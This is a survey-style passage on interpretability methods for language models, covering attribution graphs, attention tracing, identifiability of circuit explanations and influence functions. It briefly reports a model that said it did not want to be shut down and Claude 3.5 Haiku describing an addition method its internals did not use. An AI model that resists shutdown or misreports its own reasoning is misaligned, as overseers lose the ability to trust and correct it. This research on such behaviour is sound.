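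For each prompt, layer and token, the researchers then compute an error term, which is the difference between the real feed-forward output and the imitation, and add it back in. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation (the rescaling of vectors between steps) at their values from the original run. The adjusted replacement model then reproduces the original output exactly. This is not evidence that the explanation is right, because even a useless imitation would give the right output with all its errors added back.

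Freezing makes the mathematics simple. Between one feature and the next, the model now only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is

effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (fixed weight from s to t)

and the total input to t is the sum of all such effects. Suppose features for "Texas" contribute 3 to a feature that promotes "Austin", features for capitals contribute 2 and an error term contributes 1. Exactly half of the total of 6 comes from "Texas". This avoids the trouble that Integrated Gradients had with OLMoE, where the scores failed to add up. But shares and counterfactual effects still come apart, because a feature is active only if its total input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold here is 4, removing the "Texas" features leaves 3 and silences the "Austin" feature completely.

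Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning algorithm ranks the nodes (features, error terms and prompt tokens) by their influence on the output along all paths, and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for roughly 80% of that influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

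The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or boost a group of features in that model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. It might also have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

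The graph contained both routes. In the first, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these two groups activated features that promote "Austin". The second route led to "Austin" without passing through the "Texas" features.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "Austin" features but left the features that promote capitals largely unaffected, and the model named state capitals other than Austin. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals and the "Austin" features, but hardly affected the "Texas" features. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

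Suppression is limited evidence because damaging almost any part of a mechanism can spoil its output. In the next test, Lindsey and colleagues predicted a specific new answer. They made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found features for "California" where the first graph had "Texas". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the "Texas" features were a by-product with no role in choosing the answer. Similar swaps worked with places other than US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

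*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, reports the same pattern in Google's much smaller Gemma 2 2B. Given a slightly reworded prompt, the model activated "Texas" features and then "Austin" features, with shortcuts operating in parallel.

### How much the checks prove

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. The usual intervention fixes all layers up to a chosen point at their altered values, so any effect on features before that point must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and treat changes in the model's output as the most important test. Ameisen and colleagues report that they usually altered whole groups of features at once, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues, however, chose their labels and groups before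 measuring the results, so the results could not have influenced those choices. The Dallas experiments are therefore good evidence for the broad route through Texas but much weaker evidence for any individual connection.

In more systematic checks, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same small change in the original model and in the adjusted replacement model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more trustworthy for connections between immediate neighbours than for distant ones.

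Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They defend this by saying the cases are existence proofs, meant to show that a mechanism operates somewhere in a model, not how common it is. This is reasonable, but it means we cannot infer from the Dallas result how often Haiku answers factual questions in two steps.

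Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them changed the last word and some of the words leading up to it. When the researchers injected a different planned word into 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. An output token can therefore be caused by features that were active several tokens earlier and represent a word the model had not yet written. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either Haiku doesn't always plan or the transcoder misses some of its plans.

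The other case is the sum 36 + 59. One path in the graph estimated the size of the answer, while another used a stored fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, so the explanation isn't perfect. When Haiku was asked how it got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Nothing in the graph resembled that procedure, so in this case at least, the reply was a poor account of what caused the answer.

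### Planning in open models

The rabbit example raised the question of whether other models also plan ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans. The model must contain a representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write a context that fits the word (backward planning). Reading a future word from the model's internal activity is not enough, because the model might not use that information.

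One study tested five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. One task used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

The graphs contained features for "accountant" that fed into features promoting "an". Hanna and Ameisen set these planning features to zero in cases where a model had succeeded, and it did worse on "an". They then multiplied the features' activity by five in cases where it had failed, and it did much better. Boosting random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is far more common and the model would choose it with or without a plan. If so, the features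 for the planned noun and the model's default are redundant causes of "a".

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" features raise the score for "an" directly. They boosted the planning features again while freezing all the others, which blocks any indirect effect. The benefit largely disappeared, so much of the effect seems to pass through the features in between.

The results for rhyming couplets were weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the altered second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original ones did, so there was little sign of planning backwards. Some features did seem to contribute to planning short phrases, such as "in the night". Planning improved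 with size within the Qwen family, so the rabbit mechanism in Haiku may develop only in larger models, but differences in training could also explain why Haiku has it.

### Circuits for images

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images and text. They gave it a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those from a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to match Earth. They also traced a familiar error, miscounting the fingers on a six-fingered hand. The image strongly activated features for hands in general, which activated features for "five", while the features for "6" stayed about as weak as those for unrelated numbers.

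Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on a version of Gemma in which transcoders had replaced the feed-forward layers. They say the interventions prove the circuits are causal, but the experiments show how the replacement works. They did not intervene in the original model, the step that made the Dallas result convincing. The finger explanation is plausible, and it could help a developer decide whether to retrain the vision part of the model or the language part, but it is still a hypothesis about Gemma itself.

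### What the scores measure

The error terms offer a way to grade a graph, because influence that starts from an error term has no explanation. Researchers usually report two scores between 0 and 1:

- the completeness score takes each node, works out what fraction of its incoming influence comes from features or prompt tokens and not from error terms, and averages the results, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output;
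- the replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that one can follow all the way back to the prompt without running into an error term.

In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues reported a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 for a transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. The transcoder activates exactly 360 features per token, and training determines how many each layer gets. Giving every layer ten features instead lowered the scores to 0.894 and 0.577.

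The two scores can differ so much because small losses compound. If each step in a path kept 90% of the influence, a four-step path would keep 66% and a five-step path 59%. A graph can therefore explain most of what reaches each node and still leave more than a third of the output without a complete explanation.

Neither score measures whether the features play the same role in the original model, and a higher score does not always mean a better imitation. One of the rival transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained had clearly the worst reconstruction of the four, leaving 32% of the variation in the feed-forward outputs unexplained, but it came second on the replacement score. They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, which gave influence more paths that bypass the error terms. The transcoder with the highest replacement score left 27% of the variation unexplained.

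Comparisons between papers are also risky. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement, but for much smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The choice of prompts matters too. Zhuo and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts that the model completed correctly, excluding any that already contained the answer. This leaves out simple copying, one of the things the graphs capture worst.

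Error terms sometimes hide the cause of an output. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. They couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this. This is a problem for safety research, since unusual prompts are often the ones that most need an explanation.

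### Why attention looked where it did

A graph with frozen attention can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces this output to "Sally" in the prompt, but doesn't show how the attention heads found that word and not another one. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traces the answer "B" to the letter B next to 1945, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

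The Anthropic team described this as one of the method's most significant limitations, and said that for many prompts it made the graphs essentially useless. Four months later they published a partial remedy. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features, so that the score behind an attention weight becomes a sum over pairs:

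score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of (activity of i at the query position) × (activity of j at the key position) × (the head's fixed weight for that pair) + bias and error terms

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles specifically. Kamath and colleagues removed the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" from these heads' input at "Sally". The model then stopped copying "Sally" and produced generic aunts' names instead.

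The experiment also exposed redundancy among the heads. The researchers had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all heads, they suspect because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't altering, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. Freezing thus makes a mechanism easier to find partly because it keeps other heads from compensating.

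In the multiple-choice question, heads attended to the option that carried "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to option A or C shifted the model's answer accordingly. Using a question about whether bananas are yellow, Kamath and colleagues found that some heads respond when two things fit together and others when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question. A graph with frozen attention would not have shown the heads' role, because nearly the same features were active on "banana" in both versions of the question and only the heads' responses differed.

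The method still leaves much unexplained. A head may attend to one word only because nothing else scored higher, and the method does not automatically identify the features that kept the other scores low. Kamath and colleagues also could not fully explain how the "correct answer" features on 1945 arose, because error terms obscured the path from the question. To track individual heads, they switched to a different way of extracting features, which makes effects that pass through feed-forward layers no longer linear.

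*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits query-key space into a small number of interpretable parts and finds that attention scores are high when a query and a key align within them. Tools have lagged behind this research. CLT-Forge, which Draye and colleagues released for training transcoders and making graphs, still holds attention patterns fixed.

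### One prompt at a time

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare an attribution graph to the execution trace of a computer program, because it shows the steps taken for one prompt and not the general algorithm. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. The graphs show separate lookup features instead, possibly because transcoders break up smooth geometric structures.

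Labels can make a feature sound more general than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" did so in only some of the contexts, so suppressing it on one prompt would be weak evidence about the others. Researchers can get around this by grouping features, but they have to judge which features belong together.

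The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. In activation patching, too, the researcher first chooses a contrast and then looks for what differs.

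The most awkward objection, which *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges, is that a transcoder could reproduce a layer's outputs perfectly by a different mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose true workings were known. The cross-layer transcoder matched the model's behaviour but rewrote a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations, which hid the intermediate steps. The penalty for active features encouraged this rewriting.

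This bias does not undermine the Texas step in the Dallas example, because it tends to omit steps rather than invent them, and the California swap worked in Haiku itself. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful. It could be a memorised association or a longer route that the transcoder has compressed. The shortcuts in Gemma suggest a real association, since the first Gemma tools used a separate transcoder for each layer, which cannot compress steps in quite the same way. To settle the matter for Haiku, someone would have to block the Texas step completely and measure how much of the preference for "Austin" remained.

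## Whether an internal explanation is the only one that fits

The published experiments fit both explanations of the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Researchers call an explanation identifiable when it is the only one that satisfies the stated criteria. One of the strictest criteria is causal abstraction, which requires a network's internal states to match the steps of a simple algorithm.

Suppose a network sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the two results. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher

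1. runs it on an input whose left pair matches and whose right pair doesn't, so that the correct answer is "no";
2. runs it on another input, whose left pair doesn't match, and saves the activity that supposedly represents the result for the left pair;
3. runs the first input again with the saved activity in place of the original.

In the algorithm, changing the left result to "no match" makes both results the same, so the answer becomes "yes". The network should switch to "yes" too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The procedure is activation patching with an algorithm used to predict the result of every patch.

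### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to list the candidate explanations one by one. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

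| a, b | a or b | a and b | a without b | b without a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first method uses the second and third columns, and the other uses the fourth and fifth. They always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values, so they are different claims about what happens inside the network.

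Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the steps. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

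These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. Also, running a circuit on its own shows that it can do the task, but not that the full network relies on it. Either switch of the OR lamp would pass the same test. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because the swaps took place in the full network.

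Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network with more to do should use its neurons more efficiently. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s also had many valid circuits, with 3,209 in the last few layers alone.

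### Matching any network to any algorithm

The steps of an algorithm often don't correspond to individual neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that describes a layer's activity in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates between runs and reverse the map to return to the original coordinates. Most studies allow only linear maps, usually rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

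Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without the restriction. Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. Some alignment map matches them perfectly, provided that

- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer;
- in every layer, some state of activity leads to each possible output;
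- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The second condition means that a layer's activity identifies the input completely, so a sufficiently complicated map can calculate any intermediate value the algorithm uses from that activity. After a swap, the map can turn the new combination of values into activity that produces the algorithm's answer, because the third condition guarantees that such activity exists. The map can therefore implement the algorithm even if the network does not. Since every algorithm passes this test, passing it is no evidence that the network uses a particular one, and causal abstraction is uninformative unless researchers limit the maps.

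The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, and finding one from a limited set of examples could still be impossible. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training maps on a three-layer network for the task with two pairs of objects. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seems to show where the network makes its comparisons. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where the comparisons happen. The most complex maps reached more than 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. For an algorithm that simply copies the first object, however, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, perhaps because even the nonlinear maps were too small.

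The same thing happened with Pythia, a family of open language models. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and an algorithm that works out the order of the names and then chooses one. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights and to every trained model except the two smallest, which never learn the task and were matched less accurately. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map fitted it almost perfectly from the start of training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely.

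Another experiment tested whether the map had memorised names or found the model's own procedure for tracking them. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training sentences, whereas a map that had found the procedure should have worked on new names. Requiring the map to work on new names would therefore have shown that these matches were false, even though they scored well on new sentences with familiar names.

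### False matches with linear maps

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that linear maps can also produce false matches, although they had seemed safer. The researchers invented a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but Pythia-1b has a direction in its activity that separates men from women, and an unrelated direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can join the two so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever a layer has two directions of this kind and separates the inputs clearly enough. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers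 rotations.

The carried 1 in addition is a reasonable thing to look for inside a language model. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry, while 18 + 11 does not, so copying the "no carry" state from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier research had failed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations, but a slightly more flexible linear map produced the expected changes. However, the two dimensions that the map found seem to matter little to ordinary addition. Deleting them lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

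The deletion result is strong evidence against the carry explanation but not proof, because other components may have compensated, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. They also plotted where ordinary prompts fell among the states that the map could reach. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the carry, ordinary sums lay in a neutral region between the regions that raised and lowered the answer by 10.

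The Dallas experiment is less exposed to this problem, because Lindsey and colleagues did not train their features to make the swap succeed. Sutter and colleagues do suspect that similar methods could merge two unrelated directions into one feature, but they didn't test this.

### Effects that vary from prompt to prompt

In language models, researchers usually find a circuit by measuring each connection's effect on many prompts, averaging the results and keeping the connections with the largest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examined how stable this procedure is. For two tasks in GPT-2 small, the study calculated the exact effect of altering each connection for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With a popular gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation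 often exceeded the average.

They then drew 100 new samples from the same prompts, with repeats allowed, and used each sample to search for a circuit. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.56. Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. At 0.56, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80.

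The settings of the search mattered even more. In one task, the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt. For a version of Llama with a billion parameters, two reasonable settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was clearly better. The results for the other two tasks are weaker evidence of multiple explanations, because every setting produced a circuit that disagreed with this model on at least 69% of prompts, and circuits that inaccurate would be expected to differ from one another. Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with a lack of identifiability but doesn't prove it, since some of the instability may come from small samples and rough approximations.

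Variation between prompts is a smaller problem when tracing a single answer, because a researcher can calculate a connection's effect exactly for one prompt and one chosen replacement. The variation matters when someone assumes that a connection important for one answer is equally important for the next.

### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for rival circuits in GPT-2 using the sentences about Mary and John. They required each circuit to do the task alone, with every other connection set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of roughly 32,500, and each chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, while two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches,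 only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the normal model uses both circuits and that neither is merely a backup. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. If the circuits worked like the two switches of the OR lamp, the second would be enough when the first was removed. But when they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. So either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes when the first circuit is missing. A search over so many connections could also assemble a working circuit from parts that contribute little to the full model's answer.

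They have better evidence of redundancy on a smaller scale. They found a chain of three connections that by itself chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

### Zeroing and resampling the same neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) worked with groups of 12 neurons, small enough to let Yavuz test all 4,096 subsets of each. In the first study, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons with large effects and set them to zero, which cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The selected neurons also had nearly the same effect on ten new questions.

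This is weaker evidence than it looks that the neurons hold the answer. When Yavuz replaced their activity with the values they had taken on other capital questions, the preference barely changed. Their activity was nearly the same on every question, typically differing from its average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53.

Both measurements are correct, but they measure different effects. The model depends on a steady signal from these neurons to do the task well, and zeroing removes that signal. Resampling keeps the signal and changes only the part specific to the question, which here was almost nothing. The neurons are therefore part of the reason the model can answer at all, but they don't explain why it answered "Paris" rather than "Stockholm".

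The second study used riddles with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each riddle, Yavuz copied the activity of 12 selected neurons from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model give the intermediate step a higher probability than the correct answer. Copying the activity of random neurons never had this effect. For the Lion King riddle, between four and eight of the 12 neurons were enough, depending on the model.

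In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was much more common when the model was unsure. It happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer originally led by less than four points, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the four-point cutoff after seeing some of the results, and the lead varies between riddles, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

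Still, simple arithmetic would produce this pattern, because the neurons' effects in this study roughly added up. Suppose each of 12 neurons moves the score by one point. If the correct answer leads by three, any four neurons can overturn it, so the 12 can be divided into three separate groups that each do so. If it leads by seven, overturning it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. Separate groups of this kind are portions of one combined effect, so they are poor evidence for rival mechanisms.

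Pushing a model towards "Simba" also reveals little about what produced "Scar". Activity copied from an unrelated riddle typically removed 85% to 92% of the preference for the right answer, so much of the effect came from disrupting the original answer. The neurons did, however, mainly affect their own riddle, where they moved the score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the original lead, compared with less than a fifth of that lead on other riddles.

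### Why several explanations can all be causes

These results don't rule out tracing an output to a component. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that redundant causes, like the switches of the OR lamp, can each play a causal role. A complete account lists them all. Mueller concludes that researchers may have to search over sets of components, not just single ones, although it is often unclear which sets to try.

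Combining the 536 readings of each XOR circuit doesn't produce a better explanation, because they assign conflicting meanings to the same neurons. Méloux, Portet and colleagues discuss the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network's behaviour. Physicists similarly accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

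This response is fairly convincing for tracing a particular output, because removing a neuron has the same effect whether we read the neuron as "a or b" or as something else. Only the description of the algorithm remains open. The response is less convincing for predicting what a model will do next. Two explanations can make the same predictions for every prompt tested so far but different ones for an unusual prompt, which is the kind a safety reviewer will care about most. Stricter tests do rule out some explanations, as testing with new names did for the nonlinear maps and deletion did for the carry, but no known test guarantees that only one will be left.

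The evidence is mixed on whether circuits that look different also work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Both findings can be true, because the first study changed the inputs and the second changed the method. The size of the components also matters. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits built from large components are consistent for a given task but overlap heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks, while circuits built from single neurons are specific to a task but not consistent.

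### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Equal performance is weak evidence that two models work in the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks that tracked whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of neurons that carried the running result had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

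Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare models without choosing among explanations. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they make altered versions of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a model's internal activity resembles that of its own altered version more closely than that of the other model. The score is 1 if both outcomes are equally common, in which case the models count as equivalent, and 0 if each model always resembles its own version more.

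Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks built to run known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score therefore distinguishes degrees of difference, at least when the algorithms are simple and it is known which one each network runs.

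Earlier researchers had found by hand that GPT-2 models share one circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, and that Pythia models share another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, a researcher could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain. The method also uses a previously discovered circuit to decide which components are safe to alter, so an unstable circuit could make the comparison unreliable too.

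## Experiments that tie outputs to training examples

A circuit can show how a model produces an answer without showing what in the training data taught it to do so. The ideal test of a training example is to retrain the model without it, keep everything else the same and compare the results. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, define the effect of an example z on a test text x as

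effect of z = (loss on x after training on all the data) − (loss on x after training without z)

The loss is low when the model gives the text a high probability, so an example that helped has a negative effect.

This test takes too much computing for almost anyone to run on a language model. The largest dataset in *STRIDE* has about 11.4 million training examples, so testing each one would take that many training runs, and commercial models learn from far more text. Researchers therefore estimate the effects and retrain a few models to check the estimates.

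### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, give the estimate for removing one example z out of n:

change in output f ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of f)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on z)

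The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the loss on z gives one slope for each weight in the model, which describes how z was pulling on that weight during training. At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples cancel out. Removing z upsets this balance, so the weights move until the remaining pulls cancel out.

How far the weights move depends on the Hessian H, a table of how quickly each slope of the loss changes as each weight changes. The same pull moves the weights less if the loss rises steeply around their trained values than if it is nearly flat. Multiplying the pull by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives the movement, and multiplying that by the gradient of f gives the change in the output.

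The simplest possible model has one weight θ and learns the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², training sets θ to the mean, which is 4. The gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. If the output is θ itself, its gradient is 1, so the predicted change from dropping 10 is

¼ × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true fall is 2. The first-order estimate is a quarter too small because it assumes that the slope at the starting point stays constant. If 10 has weight w, the mean is (6 + 10w)/(3 + w), and its slope rises from 1.5 when w is 1 to 2.67 when w is 0.

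With a million numbers instead of four, this error would be negligible for a single example, but it can still be large for groups. Dropping both 3 and 10 from the four numbers lowers the mean by 2.5, from 4 to 1.5, but the two influences add up to a fall of only 1.25. In this model, removing k of the n examples changes the mean by n/(n − k) times the estimate, so the estimate for removing half the data is always half the true change.

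Neural networks add other errors. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, and neither is normally true. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, and the Hessian usually has no inverse because the loss is flat in many directions. Researchers work around these problems by approximating the Hessian and adding a small number to its diagonal (damping). Deng and colleagues also describe a bias against examples that the model has learned well. These examples have gradients close to zero, so they look uninfluential, which could hide passages that the model has memorised.

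### From 52 billion parameters to a poor report card

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. According to the paper, the largest models previously studied with this method had 300 million. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), reports that when a model with 810 million parameters said it did not want to be shut down, the most influential training texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the most influential texts involved survival instincts and humanlike emotions in AIs. English texts also had more influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the answer in larger models.

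A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence. But each text's influence was much smaller than the information in a typical sentence, so the models did not appear to be reciting individual texts. These findings are historically important, but they describe estimated influence, because repeatedly retraining models of this size would have been prohibitively expensive.

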